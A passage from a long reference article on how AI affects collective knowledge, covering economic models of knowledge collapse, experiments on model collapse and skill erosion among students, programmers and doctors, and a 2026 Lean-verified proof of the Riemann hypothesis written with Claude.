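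Better pooling is also the remedy with the fewest drawbacks, since in the main model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But its effect depends on which system does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back. When such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different environments. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

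The other remedy is for a regulator to make the AI's advice less accurate on purpose by adding noise to its recommendations. The regulator would first suppress the advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge recovered, it would allow advice up to the accuracy that is best in the long run. If general knowledge has already fallen so low that people's own learning could not restore it, even a complete ban comes too late.

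One moral objection is that this withholds correct advice from today's patients to protect knowledge for later ones. The calculation omits that harm because it compares policies by their long-run average, which a temporary ban does not change, however long it lasts. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible and prefers stronger pooling of validated human knowledge. Setting the right accuracy is also technically difficult. When pooling is very good and the elasticity is above 4, the formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain, so a regulator who aimed for the best level and misjudged the elasticity could easily overshoot.

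### Scientists who decide how far to reach

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) reaches more hopeful conclusions about professional researchers. In its model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions have similar answers. The AI can fill the gap between two known answers if they are close enough, but it can't go beyond the last known answer. If scientists know what a drug does at 10 mg and at 50 mg, the AI might predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Decision-makers use the AI, and scientists choose how far beyond existing knowledge to go.

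Without AI, a discovery at distance d from the edge of existing knowledge is worth d − d²/6q, where q is the most uncertainty a decision-maker will accept. The second term is the value lost to doubt about the questions in between. If the AI can cover that whole distance, it removes the doubt and the discovery is worth the full d.

Suppose q is 10 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the best distance is 30, and the discovery is worth 15. An AI that can span a gap of 10 makes a discovery at that distance worth only 10, so scientists ignore it. If it can span 20, a discovery at 20 is worth 20, and scientists stop there instead of going to 30. If it can span 40, they go to 40. So scientists ignore weak AI, take smaller steps with moderate AI and take larger steps with strong AI. In Gans's own hypothetical example, drug researchers who would normally raise the dose by 50 to 70% between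 tests settle for steps of 30 to 40% because the AI can handle those. Moderate AI shortens the steps only when research costs are low enough.

Gans calls the shorter steps an efficiency gain because the results are more useful to decision-makers. But in his analysis, a planner who also cared about future research would keep taking longer steps than scientists do for part of the middle range. He also warns that scientists may crowd into the subjects decision-makers ask about, and neglect unexplored ones, if AI shows them those questions.

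Gans reaches a different result from Acemoglu and colleagues because he assumes that scientists earn rewards in proportion to what their discoveries are worth to decision-makers. AI makes discoveries more usable, so it gives scientists more reason to make them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, learners earn nothing for what they add to general knowledge. If both models are roughly right, collapse is a greater danger for knowledge that people share without pay, such as solutions to software bugs, than for research that someone funds. But AI never makes discoveries itself in Gans's model, so the model can't show what scientists would do if they had to compete with AI that did.

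### When knowledge grows but human inquiry dwindles

A small example shows what changes when AI also makes discoveries. It is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let K be a community's stock of shared knowledge, which changes each year according to

K' = (1 − d)K + cs + r

In this model, d is the share of the stock of shared knowledge that goes stale each year, c is what people would add each year if everyone inquired, s is the share of people who do, and r is what AI discovers each year. The stock settles at (cs + r)/d, where additions equal losses.

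Let d be 0.1 and c be 10, and suppose at first that AI discovers nothing. If everyone inquires, the stock settles at 100. If the share who inquire then drops to 40%, the stock falls slowly, to 94 after one year and about 75 after five, and eventually settles at 40. Someone who measured the stock soon after the change would see only a small decline, even though contributions had dropped by 60%.

If AI discovers 20 units of knowledge a year while 40% of people still inquire, the stock settles at 240 units, more than twice what it was when everyone inquired and there was no AI. But people supply only 4 of the 24 new units each year, or a sixth.

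The two outcomes are different problems, although people often call both a loss of knowledge. Without AI discoveries, the community ends up knowing less, which is bad for anyone who needs a cure or a working bridge. With AI discoveries, it has more findings than ever, and the only reason to object is if you care who does the inquiring or whether people understand the results. K includes verified findings that nobody understands, so it could rise while the number of understood findings fell.

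Much depends on whether AI needs human discoveries to make its own. In the table, one AI discovers 20 units a year regardless of what people do, while another discovers five times what people contribute, perhaps because it extends their results.

| Share of people who inquire | Stock if AI always discovers 20 | Stock if AI discovers five times the human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 600 |
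| 40% | 240 | 240 |
| 10% | 210 | 60 |
| None | 200 | 0 |

With inquiry at 40%, the two communities look identical, even in the share of discoveries that people supply. If inquiry then falls further, one community loses little of its knowledge and the other loses most of it. To tell beforehand which community they lived in, people would have to know what the AI's discoveries depended on, because counting discoveries would not distinguish the two.

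The example takes the share of people who inquire as given, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it depends on K and on the quality of the AI's advice. They also consider AI that generates new knowledge by itself. This rules out total collapse, but more accurate advice still lowers the stock of knowledge if AI's rate of discovery stays the same. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of their paper, therefore states that public knowledge will erode unless AI's own contribution is very strong. If the same advances make AI better at both advising and discovering, the stock could rise or fall.

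### Whether AI still needs what people find out

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train each new model partly on the output of the previous one. Le (2026) did this in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* with a simple statistical model of the text of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When the models were trained only on their predecessors' output, the twelfth generation had lost four-fifths of the book's rarer words. When 10% of each generation's training text was fresh human writing, the loss levelled off at about half, and with 50% it was 14%. Keeping all the earlier text in the training data, including the original, prevented the loss completely.

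An archive can't help when the facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each a home city, and trained successive versions of a small language model on text that was 30% fresh. When nobody moved, versions that built on their predecessors gave the correct city for 65% of the people, more than models trained only on fresh text. When 40% of the people moved between generations, these versions gave the correct city for just 28% and a former home city for another 21%. The models were tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about commercial systems from the percentages, but no model of any size can learn from old text alone that someone has moved.

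New text written by people may also contain less new information than it appears to. *RAG Collapse* (2026) studies models that look up documents before answering, and finds that their answers collapse when the models themselves wrote those documents. It points out that someone who asks a chatbot for the best films and then writes an article about them in her own words is still passing on the chatbot's answer, and no detector of AI text would catch it.

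However, the outside information a model needs does not have to come from people. Le counts programs that verify correctness among the remedies that work. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and systems that search for mathematical proofs and have a program check them. OpenAI's release of new mathematical results in October 2026 fits this pattern. In such fields, AI can make discoveries without a steady supply of human ones, although in mathematics it started from what people had built. Automated laboratories could make this possible in parts of natural science, but only at the speed and cost of physical experiments.

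In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the AI research system Denario, expect AI to take over much of ordinary research. They report that in a controlled test, an AI system identified by itself the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent. They think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine existing ideas, which AI does very well, but that people will still have to frame the important questions. That last prediction is a judgement, not a finding. If it is right, AI's discoveries will eventually run short without human inquiry, though a community might not notice for years.

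Human inquiry may be safest when AI needs people to supply new facts. Le also models a population in which each person can either find something out at a cost or ask an AI that learns from what everyone writes. If finding out costs 30% of what a correct answer is worth, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. If accuracy rose above that, more people would ask the AI and fewer would supply new facts, so the next version would be worse. People would go back to finding things out themselves if accuracy fell below it. When 5% of facts change between versions, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found things out themselves to keep accuracy at 70%.

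Acemoglu and colleagues leave out this brake because they hold the AI's accuracy fixed, even as the human knowledge behind it disappears. An AI that could discover everything without people would remove the brake, and human inquiry could then dwindle without anyone getting worse answers. Le has not tested this part of the work on real people, and assumes that they notice when the AI gets worse and can still find things out for themselves.

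## How researchers' skills and training can erode

People can go back to finding things out for themselves only if they still know how, and researchers learn how mostly by doing research. If AI takes over the work that beginners learn from, a research community could keep producing results for years while training fewer people who could do research without AI.

### How beginners become researchers

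A new doctoral student in biology might spend her first months cleaning someone else's data and repeating an experiment with a well-known result. Her supervisor could do both faster, but they suit a beginner because mistakes do little harm. If the experiment fails, she has to work out whether she mislabelled a tube or the published result is unreliable. After enough failures, she can look at a surprising graph and make a good guess at what went wrong, a skill she will need later when she runs experiments whose results nobody knows in advance.

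*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes a similar apprenticeship in mathematics. Students gradually learn to tell a weak argument from a strong one and an interesting conjecture from a dull one by working through examples, failing at problems and listening to more experienced people. Some of what they learn, such as which approaches others have quietly given up on, seldom appears in print. An archive of results therefore can't preserve all the understanding that Heidari and Mohseni want a community to pass on.

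AI is often good at beginners' tasks because many people have done them before. If it cleans a research student's data, the supervisor gets results sooner and the student moves on to more interesting work. Neither has much reason to think about the judgement the student would have acquired by doing the cleaning.

Experienced researchers can lose skills they stop using, and beginners may never acquire those skills. People in either group may also believe they have a skill they lack, because the work they produce with AI is good. Someone who has lost a skill remembers what having it was like and can probably recover some of it with practice. A beginner has no such memory, and if she thinks she already has the skill, she has no reason to look for help.

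### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on beginners' learning at work. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, but the company had no commercial interest in finding the result they did. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone could search the web and was asked to finish two tasks as fast as possible, within 35 minutes. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

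The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had more practice with errors, since its typical member ran into three during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. The AI group saved little time because some members spent many minutes composing questions to the assistant. It finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance.

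Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
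| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI to explain things did about as well as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. People who copied the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that extra effort helps only if it involves thinking about the code.

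The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one package, which participants did not need to learn for their jobs. No group got help from a person, so the experiment cannot show whether AI is worse for learning than a helpful colleague. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from AI agents, which can do a whole task without anyone having to write a question.

Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned faster but less deeply with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which package to use, and asked only about matters such as business rules and the overall design. Some protected themselves by setting rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they were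 less likely to break a large problem into parts or step through code line by line to find a fault.

One could reply that these skills are becoming less necessary, as long division did. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* suggests that engineers are instead getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, and that even reading code is becoming less relevant. If so, a low score on Shen and Tamkin's quiz matters little. Shen and Tamkin disagree because people who supervise AI-written code must be able to tell when it is wrong. How much that ability matters depends on how often the AI makes mistakes that nothing else would catch.

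### Schoolchildren with a chatbot

In a larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether the design of the AI makes a difference. They randomly varied the help that nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school got with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam on similar problems without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

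| Group | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Most of the pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the answer was right only 51% of the time. This makes the result harder to interpret, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the right answers. Pupils with GPT Base may have done badly partly because they copied faulty methods, in which case a more accurate chatbot would have done less harm.

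Evidence from China suggests that the main problem is pupils letting AI do their work, rather than AI giving wrong answers. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one county for up to 30 months as they chose to take up AI. They cite tests in which leading Chinese models got about 90% of typical school questions right. After six months of AI use, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly exams were 20% lower. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework implausibly fast and got high marks, as one would expect if AI had done it. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI lost little.

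Strömberg and colleagues compared pupils who took up AI with those who never did, rather than assigning it at random. By the end, the pupils who had never used it were only about a fifth of the total, and they may have been unusually diligent. Others may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. The losses are surprisingly large for a change in homework habits, so the exact figures need confirmation. Still, the difference between pupils who kept working on their homework and those who probably didn't is much like the one Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers.

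### Experienced doctors, and people who overrate themselves

Experienced doctors may lose some of their skill after they start using AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less carefully without them.

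The study covered 1,443 examinations, but it was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed between the two periods. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe the study's findings only as consistent with deskilling, which seems right. If AI was the cause, the result is worrying because these doctors were still doing colonoscopies and had delegated only part of the searching, and only some of the time.

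People also misjudge how much they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, Dolan reports, pupils with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who used AI on tests of logical reasoning scored higher than those who worked alone but consistently overestimated their results. But Shen and Tamkin's AI users rated their learning lower than the other group did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Professional programmers may be better than schoolchildren at noticing what they haven't understood.

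### Go players and students who learned more

Go is the best-known case of people improving after a machine overtook them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, and professionals could soon study with programs better than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared this with the chance after the program's own choice. Human moves improved after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

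Some of that improvement may come from memorising the openings the programs play most, which a player can do without understanding them. The players studied were also professionals, who had learned the game before they had such programs or had strong human teachers. But the study is evidence against the idea that people give up or get worse once a machine is better than they are.

Contractor and Reyes found that even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI and had a ChatGPT account. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored about 6 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 56%, and its advantage was about as large a week later. These students used AI mostly to explain difficult ideas, and only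 16% had it draft answers. They spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. However, the first test had only five multiple-choice questions, and the students allowed AI broke the rules more often during testing, which could have inflated their scores.

Other trials used AI in more limited ways. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested written hints for mathematics problems on 274 people. People who saw ChatGPT's hints learned more than those who got no help, and their gains did not detectably differ from the gains of people who saw hints written by human tutors. Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an interactive class. Such gains may not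 last. *The Wrong Test* (2026) mentions a study in which the advantage from AI had disappeared three weeks later.

### What separates the harmful cases from the helpful ones

The subject and the quality of the AI do not explain the difference well. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no reliable sign that the effect depended on the discipline, the length of the study or the version of the model. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people had the same assistant and the same tasks, but average scores ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how they used the assistant.

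A better explanation is that people fail to learn, or forget, whatever step the AI does for them. GPT Base solved the problems for the pupils, who then could not solve similar ones in the exam. The Polish doctors may have left some of the searching to the AI and then searched less well without it. In the cases where AI helped, people still did the steps they needed to learn. Contractor and Reyes's students practiced writing less, but they were tested on facts they had read and asked about. A Go player can't consult a program during a match, so studying with one is useful only if it improves her own play.

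Koberda draws much the same distinction. Offloading (handing a mental task to a machine) is productive if it removes drudgery without weakening the skills that judgement depends on. It is premature if doing the task is how a person would have learned those skills. He thinks experienced mathematicians can safely offload more than students can, as long as they don't let their command of the basics decay. The endoscopy study suggests that such decay is a real risk.

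It is often hard to know in advance which tasks are drudgery. Cleaning data may waste a student's time or teach her what bad data looks like. Koberda accepts that some of the traditional struggle taught nothing, and expects that finding out which parts were useful will take evidence and many years of experience. Even when a task has something to teach, a student may be able to learn it after the AI has done the work. The two programmers with the highest average score in Shen and Tamkin's experiment let the AI write the code and studied it afterwards, though two people are too few to base a training programme on.

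Incentives also affect whether skills erode. The Go professional has to compete without AI, while the Chinese pupils got marks for homework that nobody watched them do. Doctoral students are more like the pupils, because their careers depend on papers and hardly anyone tests what they can do without AI.

### What a thesis used to show about its author

Until recently, according to Koberda, a reader of a strong mathematics thesis could reasonably infer that its author was technically competent, knew the field, had the persistence to finish and had developed some judgement, presumably with an advisor's guidance. Nobody had to test these qualities separately, because it was so hard to write a strong thesis without them.

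Now that AI can prove new theorems, a thesis is much weaker evidence of all this. This holds even for a student who never used AI, because a reader can't tell from the text. Disclosure helps only a little. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) report that one of them gave a journal his opinion of a paper in September 2026 and came to suspect that AI had written all of it. The author had disclosed some help from AI, but too vaguely to show how much of the thinking was the author's. Hadari and Koberda admit that papers were never perfect evidence. A person could always produce a correct proof by mechanical manipulation without caring what it meant, and someone today could study an AI's proof until she understood it thoroughly.

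Writing a thesis is part of a student's training as well as a test of what she understands. Hadari and Koberda point out that mathematicians make discoveries, change their definitions and find new questions while writing. A student who has AI write her thesis may therefore not develop some of the understanding that the thesis would once have demonstrated. Universities could test understanding in other ways, and Koberda wants examiners to give more weight to the oral defence, but better tests would not replace the training that comes from writing.

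Koberda wants doctoral programmes to produce people with what he calls intellectual agency. They should be able to choose worthwhile problems, recognise what they don't understand, reject bad suggestions from people or machines, and connect a result to the rest of the subject. He argues that this takes technical skill as well as the ability to manage an AI, because only someone who knows the mathematics can tell whether an obstacle is a detail or a flaw in the whole idea. He allows that AI might offer a shortcut to this judgement, but nobody knows yet. In the meantime, he proposes that students do some of their work without AI, to build and test their own abilities, and some with as much AI as they like.

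It may be hard to keep the first kind of work free of AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in another pilot despite explicit warnings. These were paid participants with little at stake. A student with a deadline has a stronger motive to cheat, but also more reason to want the skill.

A field can also lose expertise because fewer people enter it. Koberda mentions that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional project begun now could prepare them for a career that may no longer exist in recognisable form. Koberda fears that talented students will reach the same conclusion on their own.

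### From an hour's experiment to a generation of researchers

These experiments show that people can finish a task with AI without learning what they would have learned by doing it themselves. But most lasted hours or weeks, and none followed doctoral students through their training. Concluding that a research community will lose its expertise also requires assuming that students don't catch up later, that enough of them are affected, and that their teachers don't adapt.

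In the longest record, from Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exam scores fell fully within about six months of a pupil's starting to use AI, but entrance-exam scores took about two years to fall by the full 18% for university and 24% for senior high school. Short experiments may therefore understate the harm, which perhaps grew because pupils who missed one topic found the next one harder. However, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. Pupils or teachers seem to have been adapting, though the loss was still large.

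A research community's future depends heavily on whether losses of skill compound. Suppose, for illustration, that AI leaves new researchers with 90% of the skill their teachers had. If each generation then passes on only 90% of what it received, the fifth will have 59% of the original skill. If later generations can make up any further losses through books, AI tutors or their own research, skill will stay at about 90%. An experiment on a single group of students can measure the first drop, but it can't show whether the loss will compound.

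The quality of research may not soon show whether researchers' skills are eroding. People who finished their doctorates before ChatGPT appeared will hold senior posts for decades, and they can catch errors that their students would miss. A department could therefore produce good research for many years after it had stopped training people who could replace its senior staff.

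## Proofs that are verified before people understand them

Even senior people in a field may not understand everything it produces. In 2026, AI systems began to write mathematical proofs that a computer could confirm before anyone could fully explain them. The best-known case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. A day later, the people who maintain the checking software declared the proof correct, although Alpöge had not yet mastered parts of it.

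### Coloured maps and the purpose of a proof

Mathematicians had argued about a similar case fifty years earlier. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it could be coloured with four colours if every smaller map could. This meant that no smallest exception could exist, so there were no exceptions. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

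The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to read a proof through and check it for themselves. He imagined a community with a genius called Simon, whose colleagues admired him so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that relying on Appel and Haken's computer had the same form. People had better reasons to trust the computer than to trust Simon, but these were reasons about machines and programs, so the theorem now rested partly on something like an experiment. In 2005, Georges Gonthier addressed much of the worry about reliability by rewriting the whole proof so that a general-purpose checking program could verify it, though this did not make the 1976 argument any more illuminating.

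In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that people were unhappy with the proof of the four-colour theorem mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. Few had doubted that it was. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that counting theorems is a poor way to measure this.

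Thurston had learned this from his own career. In the 1970s, he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book) so fast, and wrote down so little of his thinking, that other mathematicians left the subject. They expected him to finish it, although many good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field grew. His story suggests that a very fast source of correct results can drive people out of a field, even when the author understands all the results and would gladly explain them.

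### What a proof assistant checks

Alpöge wrote his proof in a proof assistant called Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proving them in steps small enough for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel has had bugs (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

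Even when the kernel works correctly, people still have things to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that an author can add extra axioms, and so assume something instead of proving it, or fill a gap in the proof with a placeholder called "sorry". Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended is harder to notice. Someone who wanted to prove that there are infinitely many primes might write that for every number n there is a prime p, and forget to add that p must be larger than n. Lean would then accept the proof "take p to be 2".

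The kernel also doesn't show which steps of a proof matter, or whether the proof's method would work on other problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also imparting understanding, but Lean supplies only the certainty.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann zeta function is built from the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, where s can be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other points all have a real part of exactly ½, and so lie on one vertical line. Their positions limit how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. If the conjecture is true, the estimate for primes up to a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million,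 in a count of 37.6 billion.

The proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and one common form of its generalisation, though news reports differ on whether it covers the original or a generalised version. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists five theorems, including the original hypothesis and the corresponding claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 3. The proof doesn't cover the many other kinds of L-function. The company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these on 29 November, but the extension relies on three outside results taken as axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, someone still had to confirm that these axioms matched the published theorems.

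The proof covers more than the original Riemann Hypothesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors, and several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy in case the original contained code designed to fool them. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, endorsed the result.

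All this took about a day, though Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* had predicted that it would take weeks. The claim came from Anthropic, which had a lot to gain because it was preparing for its stock market debut, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But nobody had to trust the company. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, a version of the same AI that helped to write the proof, but the verdict came from conventional programs. He published the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat the run without Claude.

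Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers released a much shorter version on 25 November, again written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, and it passed every check that Rubinstein ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 1 December, Root.cz knew of no serious error in the original. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). That listing casts no doubt on the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. There is very good reason to believe that the theorem is true, but mathematicians have yet to absorb its proof in the way they normally would.

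### What people could not yet explain

Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge did not consider himself an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned that his account of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The code was also hard to learn from. Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and the final argument made up just 6.6% of the total. Much of the rest built up established mathematics that Lean's library had lacked. Alpöge had also claimed that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, which several outlets repeated, but he later said this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

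People can follow parts of the argument, though. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out its main steps. The hardest step shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout some very long ranges of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, these sums would exceed the limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other, so there are none to the left either. A number theorist would find these last two steps familiar.

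The limit is the hard part to prove. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. He replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For sums over primes up to a million, it has about a thousand links. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide in the ordinary language of number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, but it only reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

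In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, this finding is verified but not yet understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people use unexplained AI results in the same way. They would label such results as not yet understood and prioritise research into why they are true. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians can immediately drop that assumption without knowing how the proof works.

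### Four things mathematicians do

Hadari and Koberda argue that once the proof was certified, mathematicians could give public grounds for accepting the theorem, but they would need more mathematics to say why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead. They divide mathematical activity into knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out. They mention polyhedra, solid shapes with flat faces, in a different context. A famous fact about these shapes illustrates how the four differ.

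A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that the same calculation gives 2 for every polyhedron without dents or holes. Hadari and Koberda use "knowledge" to mean the body of results available to the community, together with the arguments for them. A student who looks up Euler's formula and a checked proof has access to this knowledge, even if she can't follow the proof.

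She understands the formula when she sees what keeps the answer at 2. If she draws a line between opposite corners of one face of the cube, she adds one edge and one face, and because edges are subtracted, the answer doesn't change. If she puts a new corner in the middle of an edge, she splits that edge in two, so the answer is still 2. She can now predict what will happen in cases nobody has shown her. She may also suspect that a solid with a hole through it could give a different answer, and for a picture frame the answer is 0.

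Hadari and Koberda use "making sense" for a larger-scale process, in which people fit a result into the rest of mathematics and revise the rest to accommodate it. Mathematicians eventually realised that Euler's number depended on the overall shape of a surface and had little to do with flat faces. It is 2 for any surface that can be moulded into a ball and 0 for any that can be moulded into a ring. This realisation helped create topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, and let people ask questions that they could not have asked about polyhedra alone.

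Mathematicians have to figure things out before they have anything to prove. People had studied polyhedra for two thousand years before Euler compared the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, and he had to introduce a word for the edges to do so. Hadari and Koberda describe this kind of work as finding the language and ideas that make a disorganised situation intelligible. Their example is a 17-page handwritten letter in which Robert Langlands proved very little but started a research programme that has since filled thousands of pages.

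The work doesn't divide neatly into knowledge supplied by AI and three other activities left to people. Alpöge chose the setting and says that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Working out how to replace Stepanov's technique looks at least partly like figuring out. Hadari and Koberda accept that understanding may no longer be exclusively human. Their distinction is more useful for seeing what a certificate leaves undone than for predicting which jobs will remain for people.

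### A backlog of results

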